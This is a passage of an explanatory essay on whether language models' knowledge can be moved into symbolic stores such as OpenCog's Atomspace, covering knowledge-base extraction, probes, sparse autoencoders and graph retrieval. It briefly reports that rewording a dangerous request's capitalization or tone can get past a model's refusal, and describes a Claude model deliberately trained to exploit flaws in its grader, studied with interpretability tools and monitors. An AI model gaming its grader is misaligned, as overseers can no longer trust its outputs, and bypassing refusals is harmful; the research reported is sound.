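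Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, count the use of code interpreters as neuro-symbolic, although they leave open in a footnote whether a Python interpreter counts in quite the same way as a logic solver. If it does, nearly every leading chatbot is already neuro-symbolic, and Marcus is right, but his claim is much less interesting. Networks do work better when they can hand exact procedures to a program, but that isn't a reason to take concepts out of the network, because the model only has to write the program.

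There are still signs that models rely on familiar material. Li, a researcher at Oxford, renamed the identifiers in a set of Lean exercises about whole numbers so that models had to work from the definitions alone. All the models he tested took longer, but that doesn't mean they failed, and people also slow down when the notation is strange.

### Do networks need symbols to think?

Goertzel's complaints rest on an older argument that thinking requires symbols. In the 1980s, the cognitive scientists Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that anyone who can understand "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs". A symbolic system gets this ability automatically, since it only has to swap two symbols. An ordinary neural network isn't guaranteed to have it, so Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that such networks were not good models of the mind.

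Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, argue that neural networks can now combine ideas in new ways, which weakens the case for symbolic processing. Even in GPT-2, a small model by later standards, about 67% of the sentences produced had a grammatical structure found nowhere in the training data. Larger models combine ideas that are unlikely to have appeared together, as in a Shakespearean poem that proves there are infinitely many primes. The researchers still think symbols are useful for describing the problem a mind has to solve, but not necessarily the process that solves it. Arithmetic, for example, describes what a cashier has to work out, however the cashier's brain does it. They also point out that the networks learned from language and computer code, which are products of symbolic systems.

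The case for moving concepts out of the network is good but has gaps, some of which its proponents list. Changing the capitalization or tone of a dangerous request can make a model answer it when it would otherwise refuse. Models train on trillions of words, while a person needs perhaps 10 million to 100 million. Models can reverse a fact in the text they are reading but often fail to reverse one they learned in training, which is very close to the problem Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind.

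That last difference is a real argument for a store, since a program can search a triple from either end. But the argument is about memory, while Griffiths and colleagues are writing about how minds work. People who don't need symbols to think may still want written records.

### What explicit statements offer

The case for explicit statements is strongest where someone needs a guarantee. Belle and Marcus point out that a neural network computes probabilities over possible outputs, so it may produce one that breaks a rule, which matters in safety-critical applications. Developers can train the network with a penalty for breaking the rule, but Belle and Marcus report that it may still break the rule after training, and that it sometimes learns something different from what the developers intended. A rule that must never be broken therefore has to be enforced outside the network, by a program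 that can reject the output.

In a 2023 paper, Marcus and Douglas Lenat, the founder of Cyc, suggested that ideas from Cyc could help make generative models trustworthy. People could inspect Cyc's reasons, which attracted the Cleveland Clinic, but only because others had spent decades writing statements by hand. A language model could now do most of the writing, which makes the approach more practical than it was when Lenat started, though someone would still have to check what the model wrote.

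Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, agrees in *LLMs and Beyond* that a model can't tie what is in its weights to sources, but he rejects the symbolic remedy. He also finds ordinary retrieval crude, because it cuts text into chunks whose meaning the model has to reconstruct, without the surrounding context, every time it reads them. He proposes Large Knowledge Models, which would store bundles of embeddings outside the network, with each bundle linked to its sources. An editor could add a bundle without disturbing the rest, software could filter out errors and merge duplicates, and the system could keep the results of its reasoning for later use. Much of the reasoning machinery would remain neural, but the models could be smaller because they would have less to memorise.

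If this worked, it would provide sources and corrections without any symbols, but keeping the store consistent would be harder. "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and "Sydney is the capital of Australia" have the same subject and almost the same words, so their embeddings are likely to be close together. Distance between embeddings is therefore a poor guide to whether two statements agree. In a knowledge graph, a program could apply the rule that a country has one capital, with exceptions such as South Africa, and find every conflicting capital in a single pass. A language model could also spot the contradiction if it saw both statements, but a store of a million statements has about 500 billion pairs. A search for near neighbours would cut that number drastically, but the model would still have to judge each remaining pair and could get some wrong.

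The other advantage of symbols is readability. An auditor can read a triple directly, but to find out what an embedding means, they have to follow its link back to the source or trust a model to translate it. Drexler doesn't object to using both, and suggests in a footnote that graph nodes could point to bundles of embeddings and bundles could cite graph nodes as sources.

Goertzel's claim about explicit statements holds up and is the best part of his case, but it has limits. A program finds only the contradictions that its rules cover, and PLN can carry a wrong number through to a conclusion without warning. The claim also applies to explicit statements from any source. The benefits are the same whether a clerk types in voting deadlines or a model copies them from an official website, so they don't depend on reading anything out of the network's activations.

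### What a metagraph would lose

Goertzel needs more than that, because he wants the Atomspace to hold the concepts that a network has learned, and he has to choose between making a concept explicit and keeping its full meaning. Suppose a friend says that Anna is prickly. The network's vector for "prickly" in that context might combine being easily offended with defensiveness, and perhaps some affection on the speaker's part. A program could store `(EasilyOffended Anna)`, which is explicit but drops the rest. It could store `(Prickly Anna)`, which keeps the word, but its meaning then depends on whatever else the store holds about prickly things, including those that are prickly in a different sense, such as cactuses. Or it could wrap the whole vector in a grounded Atom, which keeps all the information but leaves it implicit.

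Drexler's essay illustrates the scale of the problem. Sparse autoencoders break down the vector at one position in a text into dozens of weighted components, drawn from a vocabulary of millions. With a vocabulary of one million and 30 components at a time, there are more than 10¹⁴⁷ possible combinations, even before counting the weights, so no store could hold a name for each. A metagraph could list the 30 components and their weights, since an expression can be of any length, but rules would then have to apply to mixtures, and someone would have to decide what a rule should do when only 20 of the 30 components match.

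The difficulty is worse for things that people don't describe in words. Belle and Marcus say that describing a black and white image of 16 × 16 pixels would take 2²⁵⁶ statements, but that is the number of different images of that size. Describing one image takes 256 statements, one for each pixel. A set of 100,000 such images would still take 25.6 million statements, none of which would describe what the pictures showed. This difficulty is why Belle and Marcus expect neural networks to keep handling perception.

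If Goertzel is right about how language models store knowledge, moving concepts out of them will be harder. He describes a model's knowledge as a huge repository of special cases, with weights that determine which case is relevant. He doubts that models form many clear abstractions outside small worlds such as Othello, and describes their representations of real-world domains as patchworks that don't quite fit together. A program can read a concept out of a network only if the network represents it fairly clearly, so the worse a network is at abstraction, the fewer concepts can be moved.

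Goertzel's best reply would be that the Atomspace can form the abstractions itself from the network's special cases. The deep-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio and his student Edward Hu sketched a similar approach in 2023, in which a language model supplies the patterns and a second system looks for the shortest description that covers many of them. A short description is less likely to contain spurious details and more likely to fit new cases. For example, "water boils at a lower temperature the higher you go" covers thousands of separate reports from mountain villages. Goertzel likes the idea. He admits that this kind of learning has so far been mostly intractable at scale, but adds that nobody had tried it with the resources that went into GPT-4.

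In 2024 some people who had followed OpenCog for years raised a more radical objection. They argued that the project was wrong to look for a grammar at all, because natural languages have no formal grammar that a program could learn. In their view, language models succeeded because they tried only to predict words and never condensed the result into rules. One of them suspected that Goertzel was continuing with symbols because he had already invested so much in them. The same critic thought that Hyperon's network of Atoms might still be useful if it stopped looking for fixed symbols and instead regrouped words for each prediction.

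The failure of the grammar-learning loop fits this objection, but it is weak evidence that grammars are unlearnable, since the loop mainly struggled to get correct parses from raw text. Griffiths and colleagues also report that the new sentences language models produce generally obey the rules of syntax, so the models must have learned something that functions like a grammar, though this doesn't settle whether anyone can write it down. The critics have a stronger argument about method, since aiming at prediction succeeded in learning the language where aiming at an explicit description failed.

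In an earlier report, *QNRs*, Drexler proposed a middle way between text and symbols called quasilinguistic neural representations, in which embeddings replace words and a graph replaces syntax. "Dogs chase cats" would become a small graph with a vector for each word and links that mark who is chasing whom. The structure would be as exact as in a metagraph, so a program could answer "what do dogs chase?" and "what chases cats?" equally well. The vectors would keep shades of meaning that a name leaves out, such as exactly what Anna's friend meant by calling her prickly. An Atomspace could probably store such graphs already, because a grounded Atom can wrap a vector.

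The drawback is that matching becomes a matter of degree. A symbolic rule about `Human` either applies to Plato or doesn't, but a program that uses vectors has to decide how similar is similar enough, and small differences add up over a chain of steps. Suppose it accepts any match within 20 degrees, which is a cosine similarity of about 0.94. After four steps it could be 80 degrees from where it started, about the angle at which Drexler's essay treats two concepts as clearly distinct. The program would need some check to catch this drift. Drexler's idea is attractive, but it is still a proposal, and he says only that such systems could complement or replace today's models.

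The claim that a metagraph can hold what a network has learned is therefore the weakest in the argument. It is plausible for small, well-defined worlds like an Othello board, and for facts that people already state in sentences. It is unproven for the rest, and probably false if the metagraph must consist of readable symbols.

### Better together?

Belle and Marcus give good examples of combined systems that outperform their parts. In Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, a language model suggests steps for a geometry proof and a symbolic engine works out what follows from them. AlphaProof, a newer system, combines a language model with a search through proofs in Lean. Both achieved impressive results on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Belle and Marcus conclude that neuro-symbolic AI is probably necessary for progress but not sufficient by itself. They weaken their case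 by stretching the term to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and which they describe as very much in the neuro-symbolic spirit because its designers built in geometric constraints. If any built-in constraint counts, it is hard to think of a successful system that would be evidence against them. Their agreement with Goertzel is also not independent support for his view, since he says that conversations with Marcus led him to write his critique.

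In the geometry and Lean systems, the symbolic part holds rules that people had already formalized, not rules extracted from a network. These successes support giving a language model a solver or a checker, but they are weak evidence about whether filling an Atomspace with concepts from the model would work.

They also leave open which part should control the system. Goertzel told The Jim Rutt Show that the real dispute is over which component should be the hub of a hybrid system. He expected companies such as OpenAI to put language models at the centre with other tools around them, while he preferred to put the Atomspace at the centre and a language model on the periphery. He argued in his critique that connecting tools with different representations would not combine their strengths, because the combination has to happen in something flexible enough to hold them all. This was a reasonable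 position in 2023, but the strongest results since then have come from the kind of system he expected to fall short, and his own team's OmegaClaw is also controlled by a language model for now.

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton gave the best-known explanation of why this keeps happening. He argued that in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, programs with built-in human knowledge did well for a while and then lost to general methods that could use more computing power. He named two such methods, search and learning.

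This describes what happened to Cyc very well, but it fits OpenCog less well, because Goertzel also dislikes hand-written knowledge and logical inference is a form of search. The lesson applies more to the parts that people still design, such as the formulas of PLN and the division of the mind into separate processes. It also applies to the hardware. A GPU speeds up a neural network far more than a search through a graph, so extra money improves a graph-based system less. Drexler makes the related point that training can improve a network through trillions of tiny adjustments to its weights, while the older symbolic systems had nothing comparable, because a symbol can't become slightly more `Swan`. OpenCog's strengths and confidences can change gradually, but they attach to statements whose terms are already fixed.

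Potapov admits that Hyperon faces two challenges, scale and brittleness, and both count against putting the Atomspace at the centre. Language models train on trillions of tokens. If a program extracted one Atom from every hundred tokens, a trillion tokens would produce ten billion Atoms, more than 30 times the 300 million in the team's 2023 prototype. Goertzel agrees that nobody has yet built a logical system that is both general and large.

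Brittleness is the more difficult problem for the argument as a whole. Symbolic systems break when a situation doesn't quite fit their rules. The obvious remedy is now a language model, which can recognise that "person" and "human" mean the same thing or write a new rule when the old ones don't apply. But the store was supposed to make up for the model's unreliability. If the model writes the rules and decides when they apply, its mistakes go into the store. The explicit format only makes them easier to find, which is still useful, particularly if someone checks for them.

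There is a good argument for keeping facts that people need to check or change in an explicit store, and for letting programs check a model's reasoning wherever the rules are exact. Developers can do both without moving the model's concepts out of the network. Goertzel's case for moving the concepts as well depends on whether researchers can read them out of the network accurately enough for a program to reason with them.

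## Can a network's concepts be read out as explicit symbols?

Researchers can extract symbols from a network, but their quality depends on the method. Researchers who prompt a model for facts get millions of readable triples, most of them true. By training small detectors on the model's activations, they can reliably find a particular concept if they already know which one to look for. Listing all of a network's concepts without that guidance has gone less well, and in December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team announced that a complete account of a network's concepts was no longer its main goal.

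### Asking the model for facts

In 2019 Fabio Petroni and colleagues built a test called LAMA to see whether language models could serve as knowledge bases. They turned facts from existing collections into sentences with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___", and checked whether the model's most probable word was the right one. In the largest part of the test, the best model, BERT, filled about a third of the gaps correctly. LAMA covered only facts that somebody had already written down, so it couldn't reveal other facts a model had learned.

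A research group in Dresden has since built a series of knowledge bases called GPTKB, each from the answers of a single model. Its program prompts the model for facts about one subject, then does the same for every new name in the answer. It starts with the American engineer Vannevar Bush, but the choice hardly matters, because names such as New York and World War II appear one step later and lead to almost every other subject.

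The early results were large and untidy. *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (2024), which describes the first version of GPTKB, prints the entry for Vienna. It lists the Vienna Philharmonic twice and gives "Austria" as the value of "capital". A person can tell what that means, but a program that reads the triple in the usual direction will conclude that Austria is the capital of Vienna. The entry for the cartoonist Jorge Cham includes a spouse the model made up. *GPTKB v1.5* (2025) extracted 100 million triples about 6.1 million entities from OpenAI's GPT-4.1, for $14,136 in fees. People checked 100 of the triples and found 75 correct and 14 wrong. They couldn't decide about the other 11, mostly because parts of them made no sense.

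*Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (2025) looked for contradictions in that store. Marriage is symmetric, so if the store lists B as A's spouse, it should also list A as B's spouse. The auditors took 100 spouse statements that lacked the reverse and asked GPT-4.1 for it. The model gave the right name 9% of the time, gave no answer 13% of the time and invented something in the remaining cases. This is the reversal problem again, but a symbolic store can fix it easily with one rule that fills in every missing reverse statement. The auditors also found more than 4,000 triples that crossed between a fictional character and a real person. No simple rule repairs those, because the program had merged two different things under one name.

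Names are the underlying difficulty. A language model learns from words and has no identifiers for the things they stand for. Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026), in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, rebuilt the procedure around this problem:

1. The program asks GPT-5.1 for triples about an entity and puts a short description in the prompt, so that the model writes about Munich the city and not *Munich*, the 2005 film.
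2. A cheaper model decides whether the object of each triple is a name or a plain value, such as a postcode.
3. For each name, the program finds the five most similar entries in the store. The cheaper model picks one of them, declares the name new or says that it is unsure.
4. If the name is new, GPT-5.1 writes a description of it. The program compares this with existing entries of exactly the same name before adding anything.

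The result, GPTKB 2.0, has 38.4 million triples about 1.6 million entities. It took 70 days and cost $6,992. People judged 94.5% of 200 sampled triples true and 2% false. Only 75% were judged true for version 1.5, but the newer model may account for as much of the improvement as the newer procedure. A 2% error rate would mean about 770,000 false triples, though this estimate rests on four cases, so the real number could easily be half or double that.

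Duplicates fell sharply. If the program had treated every distinct name as a separate entity, the store would have had 2.3 million entities, including 365 members of the eurozone. GPTKB 2.0 lists 30 members instead of the correct 21, partly because it sometimes counts a country and its government separately. In samples of 100, nine alternative names pointed to the wrong entity and five entities had a duplicate.

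The 207,633 relations are messier. They include `distanceToDresden`, which the model generated to record that Chemnitz is 75 km from Dresden. Hu and colleagues blame the triple format, which cannot hold a third argument. This favours OpenCog, because `(Distance Chemnitz Dresden 75km)` is an ordinary expression in an Atomspace.

Each triple still lacks a source. *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) presents a website where users can trace how the program built an entry, including the candidates and the final choice. This helps them find wrong mergers but not false triples, because the history of a false triple looks just as orderly as that of a true one. The store also keeps the model's gaps in knowledge, with about 86,000 entries for the United States and 1,000 for China, and it will not gain new knowledge until someone runs the program again with a newer model.

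The easiest way for OpenCog to fill its knowledge base is to ask a language model questions. But the answers show only what the model writes when asked. To find the concepts it computes with, researchers have to examine its activations.

### Detecting a concept somebody has chosen

The standard tool is a linear probe. *How GPT learns layer by layer* (2025) defines a probe as z = Wh + b, where h is the vector of activations at some point in the network, W is a table of weights and b is a list of constants. The result, z, has one score for each possible label. Researchers collect activations from examples whose labels they know, then adjust W and b, without changing the network, until the highest score usually goes to the right label.

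The best-known success of probes involves the board game Othello. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small GPT-type network to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without showing it a board. They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white from the network's activations. Linear probes made many mistakes, but probes with an extra layer were wrong on only about 2% of squares. When the researchers altered the activations that represented a square, the network's predicted moves changed to match the altered board. The network therefore used its information about the board, which a probe's accuracy can't show by itself.

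Neel Nanda and colleagues later found out why the linear probes had failed. The network represented squares as belonging to the player whose turn it was or to the opponent, rather than as black or white, and linear probes with those labels were almost always right. Goertzel's toy example with Othello would still work only if the Atoms matched the network's categories. A program written for `(Black D3)` would have to read `(Mine D3)` instead and work out the colour from whose turn it was. Someone eventually guessed the right categories for Othello, but there may be no such tidy set for concepts like "cat" or "justice".

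Othello involves only properties of single squares. A knowledge base also needs relations, and for these Evan Hernandez and colleagues tested a formula in 2023:

```
o = W s + b
```

Here s is the vector for a subject, such as "France", partway through a language model, and o is the vector near the end from which the model predicts the object, "Paris". The model performs many layers of computation between the two. The researchers wanted to know whether the formula Ws + b, with one matrix W and one vector b, could replace all of that computation for every country. To estimate W, they measured how much each number in o changes when a number in s changes slightly, and averaged the results over a few examples. Then they tested the formula on subjects they had not used in the estimate.

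For example, in a two-dimensional latent space, let W turn (x, y) into (y, 2x), and let b be (1, 0). If France is at (1, 3), the formula gives (3, 2) + (1, 0) = (4, 2), and the word nearest to that point should be "Paris". If Japan is at (2, 1), it gives (1, 4) + (1, 0) = (2, 4), which should be near "Tokyo". The formula contains nothing specific to Japan, so a correct answer means that the network handles the two countries in the same way.

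Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations. For about half, a linear map reproduced most of the model's answers. For many others, the model answered correctly, but no linear map could reproduce its answers. A program could therefore read out some relations with one formula each but would need something more complicated for the others.

Even a relation that passes the test is still a matrix rather than a symbol. In a model with vectors of 4,096 numbers, W has almost 17 million entries. Hyperon could wrap it in a grounded Atom called `Capital`, which a program could use but not inspect. Such maps also work in only one direction. A map can lead from Angela Merkel to German, her mother tongue, but no map can lead from German back to one person, because millions of people share that mother tongue.

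A similar map can connect words with objects. In *Hybrid Machine Learning/Knowledge Base Systems Learning through Natural Language Dialogue*, Nirenburg, Krishnaswamy and McShane trained one network on how simulated objects behave when someone tries to stack them, and took word vectors from a separate language model. A matrix mapped the vectors for "block" and "ball" to the region of the matching objects, but mapped the same words elsewhere when they meant a city block or a formal dance. The objects' vectors came from how the objects behaved, so this deliberately simple demonstration suggests an answer to Goertzel's worry that Atoms written by a language model have no contact with the world.

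Newer tools do not need a relation chosen in advance. The Jacobian lens, from Anthropic, uses one linear map per layer to turn activations into the words they make more likely later on. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that sorts the activations into clusters, makes a map for each and mostly discards the clusters that give poor readings. They report, as a preliminary result, that this version is better at showing the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. In the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, such a lens might show "Texas", but it would not show that Texas contains Dallas.

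### Listing every concept

Probes find what researchers look for. Sparse autoencoders are meant to find the concepts nobody thought of. An autoencoder has an encoder, which turns an activation vector into a list of feature values, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild the vector from the list. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give the usual equations:

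```
encoder:  z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)
decoder:  ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec
loss:     ‖h − ĥ‖² + α × (penalty on z)
```

The vector h might have a few thousand numbers and z tens of thousands or more. The function σ sets most of the numbers in z to zero and keeps the rest positive. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction in latent space. The first part of the loss is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second part penalizes using many features at once. In the simplest version, the penalty is the sum of the values in z, weighted by α. A popular alternative drops the penalty and keeps only the largest values in z, for example the top 64.

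Suppose h is (3, 4), and three features have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can rebuild h exactly by setting the first feature to 3 and the second to 4, for a penalty of 7, or by setting only the third to 5, for a penalty of 5. With α at 0.1, the losses are 0.7 and 0.5, so training favours the third feature. This is right if the network has a single concept in that direction. But if the first direction means "red", the second means "square", and the training text often mentions red squares, the loss favours a "red square" feature that the network doesn't have, because it rewards short descriptions whether or not the network uses them.

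Whatever an autoencoder fails to rebuild from a model's activations can't become an Atom, however good its labels are. One way to measure what is missing is to replace the activations with the rebuilt ones and see how well the model still predicts text. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time at a single layer made a model about as good as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. He argued that papers hid this by reporting the loss on a linear scale, although a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0. Leo Gao, who worked on sparse autoencoders at OpenAI, basically agreed. Nanda did too, but warned that the conversion into computing power is hard to do accurately. Autoencoders have improved since 2024, so Bushnaq's estimate may be out of date.

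The features an autoencoder learns also depend on its random starting values. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in those values. They counted a feature as shared if the other autoencoder had one pointing in a similar direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). The pair for the small model Pythia 160M shared 42% of their features, and the pair for Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features each, shared 30%. Larger autoencoders shared a smaller fraction of their features. Many of the unshared features were easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, so a single run probably misses some sensible concepts.

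Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and found a higher rate, with a feature reappearing in about 75% of the other runs on average. The smaller model and the smaller dictionary of 16,384 features may explain much of the difference. Many features reappeared in almost every run, and a smaller group in almost none. The unstable group contributed little to rebuilding the activations or predicting the next word, and often responded to fragments of spelling or punctuation. The researchers then built an autoencoder from the features that recurred most often over several runs. It was more stable than a standard one and rebuilt activations nearly as well. OpenCog would have to do something similar, because otherwise an Atom tied to a feature could lose its meaning whenever someone retrained the autoencoder.

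The most damaging result comes from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which used 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page or an athlete plays basketball. The researchers trained probes on the activations of Google's Gemma 2 9B and compared two toolkits. One had five ordinary methods that used the raw activations, and the other added probes that used an autoencoder's features. For each task, they chose the method from each toolkit that did best on practice data, then scored it on new examples. With plenty of data, the feature probes were chosen on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding them lowered the average score slightly. The researchers also tested situations in which ready-made concepts ought to help, such as very few examples, wrong labels or a switch to another language, but on average the features did not help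 in any of them.

Probes did better when they could use more features, which suggests that most of the 113 concepts are spread over many features. Two of the researchers had helped to develop one of the types of autoencoder they tested, so they had no obvious reason to want to find it useless. One of them, Nanda, later said in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that he hadn't learned much from his team's work on autoencoders in the first half of 2024.

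Training a second network may also be unnecessary. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which he calls a working hypothesis, Cammarata argues that a network's own neurons are mostly readable. Researchers had assumed that networks pack unrelated concepts into one neuron, partly because a famous neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, blames flaws in that model's early design and reports that ordinary improvements made 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) also reports a Goodfire finding that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a language model raised its loss by only 2.9%. If this holds for the leading models, OpenCog would have a more stable set of things to attach Atoms to, because a network's neurons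 don't change when someone analyses it again. But a neuron that is easy to describe on familiar text may behave differently on unusual text, where mistakes matter most.

### One feature as an Atom

Suppose all of this works, and a program has a reliable feature for baking. It reads the activations for the sentence "Anna often bakes bread" and finds two strong features. One has the label "baking". The other is a real feature that Paulo and Belrose found in almost identical form in two runs, with the label "adverbs that express frequency, such as 'often', 'sometimes'". The program can write:

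```
(Active Baking 4.2)
(Active FrequencyAdverb 2.9)
```

An Atomspace needs something more like this, where the 3 is the evidence number of the sentence:

```
(Sentence ((Bakes Anna Bread) (stv 0.7 0.6)) (3))
```

| What is missing | What the features leave open |
|---|---|
| Arguments | who bakes, and what |
| Relations | that baking is a way of preparing food and usually needs an oven |
| Scope | whether the sentence states, denies or only imagines that Anna bakes, and when |
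| Strength | whether she bakes often or only sometimes |
| A lasting name | whether the next autoencoder will have the same feature |

The activation of 4.2 measures how far the vector extends in the direction of "baking", not how probable it is that anyone bakes, so it can't substitute for a strength. The sentence "Anna has never baked anything in her life" might produce an even higher value.

A hand-built entry contains most of what the feature lacks. *LLMs as Knowledge Workers* (Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues, 2026) shows the entry for "bake" in OntoAgent, a system whose developers have spent three decades on its store of about 9,000 concepts. The entry links "bake" to the concept PREPARE-FOOD, which requires a human agent and something edible. It then narrows the food to baked goods and names an oven as the instrument. Given the sentence "He baked a strudel" and no entry for "strudel",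 OntoAgent can infer that a strudel is a baked good.

Nirenburg and colleagues now use a language model to write such entries. In a text about repairing a ship's power panel, their system had no entry for the word "holder". Since someone was inserting a fuse into it, a holder had to be something that can receive an object. The model, Claude 4.5, proposed a container whose purpose is holding, and the new entry passed a check against the store's rules. This initial experiment covered only a handful of words, but dividing the work this way is better than naming features, because the store supplies the structure and can reject an entry that doesn't fit.

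### Are the arguments in there somewhere?

A program could look for more features in the sentence and might find "Anna" and "bread", but a list of features doesn't show who bakes what. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, explain this with "cats chase dogs". If a network represented a sentence by adding up the vectors of its words, "dogs chase cats" would give the same total. Ignoring the verb, if the vector for "cats" is (2, 1) and the vector for "dogs" is (1, 3), both sentences add up to (3, 4).

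An idea from the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, one of the co-authors, solves the problem by giving positions their own vectors. Let the subject be (1, 0) and the object (0, 1). Multiplying each number of a word's vector by each number of its position's vector gives a small table. Adding the tables for both words gives:

```
cats chase dogs:   2  1        dogs chase cats:   1  2
                   1  3                           3  1
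```

The first column now holds the subject and the second the object, so the two sentences have different representations, and a program can read off who chases whom. A real network would stretch and rotate the columns beyond recognition, but a linear map can undo that.

McCoy and colleagues tested whether networks learn this arrangement on their own. They trained a model with exactly this structure to imitate a network's vectors, then replaced the originals with the imitations. The network's behaviour changed little, if at all. They found such structure in seven language models, from GPT-2 XL to Gemma 3 27B, and studied OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b more closely on arithmetic, logic, code and language. They could also edit the structure. When they moved "clever" from the subject to the object in the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the network behaved as if the input were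 "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". The method worked for "scientist" as a subject even when the imitation model had been trained on the word only in other positions.

This is the best evidence so far for Goertzel's view that a network's knowledge can go into a metagraph. The positions correspond to the places in an expression such as `(Chase cats dogs)`, so the arguments missing from the baking example may well be recoverable. But the researchers had to propose the positions before they could test them, and they worked in domains whose structure people already understand, whereas nobody can write down the positions in a model's idea of a prickly friend. The result also poses a problem for Goertzel, because a network that already handles structure internally has less need for reasoning in an outside store.

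### Translating activations into sentences

Ordinary language can express arguments, negation and frequency, so some researchers now turn activations straight into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) uses two copies of the model being studied. The first copy reads an activation vector and writes a description of it, and the second tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Both copies first train on summaries that Claude wrote. The first copy then receives a higher reward the closer the rebuilt vector is to the original, so it learns to include the information the second copy needs.

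The rebuilt vectors account for 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals; always guessing the average vector would account for 0%. Researchers at Anthropic used the descriptions to investigate why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions showed that the model had become fixed on the idea that the user was really a Russian speaker, which led the researchers to faulty training examples that paired translated questions with untranslated answers.

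The descriptions also contain made-up details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. The descriptions are more reliable about the general theme than about specific details, which are mostly what a knowledge base needs. A statement that recurs over several neighbouring words is more likely to be true, so a program could accept only recurring statements, but it would then have fewer facts to store.

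Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also compared the method with sparse autoencoders. They asked AI agents to find out why a Claude model behaved oddly, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes. Its trainers had secretly taught it to exploit known flaws in the system that graded its answers. Agents with the text descriptions could find this cause without seeing the training data. Autoencoders did not reliably help. They had features for single habits, such as adding chocolate, but none for the idea that connected the habits. Goertzel most wants to put connecting ideas of this kind in the Atomspace.

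*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why Anthropic's team has moved away from seeking a full account of how networks work. Breaking a model down completely into understandable parts has proved difficult, while translating its activity into text is proving feasible and now forms the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production. The team says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The need for them is also more urgent, because newer models solve more problems without writing down their reasoning. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues against giving up on a full account, and points to progress in finding circuits that are both simple and faithful to the network. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's choices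 of priorities don't prove that a full account is impossible, but they do mean that OpenCog can't count on others to deliver one soon.

### What OpenCog could use

Goertzel's connection requires reading both concepts and relations from the neurons. A linear probe trained on a few hundred labelled examples would probably be enough for a concept such as "cat". The chance that this would work for relations is closer to even. If it did, developers could train probes one at a time, and a Neural Space could use them to answer selected queries from activations.

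Asking a language model for facts is a more practical way to fill the Atomspace in bulk. All of GPTKB 2.0, including its names and plain values, would take up about 63 million Atoms, roughly a fifth of what the team's 2023 prototype held. Developers would have to label every triple as a model's guess, and they could replace relations such as `distanceToDresden` with a single `Distance`.

The team's plan to train extra layers between a language model and the Atomspace is more promising than naming features one by one, because the layers could learn to produce whole expressions, including their arguments. Training them would require many sentences paired with correct Atoms. If another language model writes those pairs, the layers will learn its translation mistakes.

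A direct test of such a connection is to have a program change an Atom, let the layers carry the change back into the activations, and see whether the model's next answer changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did something similar with a rhyme. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description of Claude's plan for the next line, rebuilt the activations from the new text, and found that the line's ending matched the edited plan about half the time. A program that reasons over Atoms on the model's behalf would need a much higher success rate.

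## Do facts stored as a graph make answers more accurate?

A language model that retrieves facts usually answers more accurately than one that relies on its weights, but most of the gain comes from retrieving ordinary text. Storing the facts as a graph adds little or nothing on questions about a single fact. It helps with questions that link several facts, though less than early papers claimed. Answers are least accurate when the prompt contains only triples, which matters for OpenCog because its Atomspace would hold mostly short statements.

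### Four ways to answer one question

*When to use Graphs in RAG* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) includes a question about who founded the company Kjaer Weis and in which city that person was born. A model alone answers from its weights, so if it never learned the birthplace, it can only decline or guess.

With text retrieval, also called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a collection of documents first:

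1. The program cuts the documents into chunks of about 256 tokens.
2. An embedding model turns each chunk into a vector.
3. When a question arrives, the program embeds it too and picks the ten chunks with the closest vectors.
4. The program puts those chunks in the prompt, and the language model writes the answer.

*RAG vs. GraphRAG* (Han, Shomer et al., 2025) used these settings. Some systems replace the embeddings with keyword search, which ranks chunks by how many of the question's rarer words they contain. Both methods can fail on the Kjaer Weis question, because a page about the founder's childhood may never mention the company and so may rank low.

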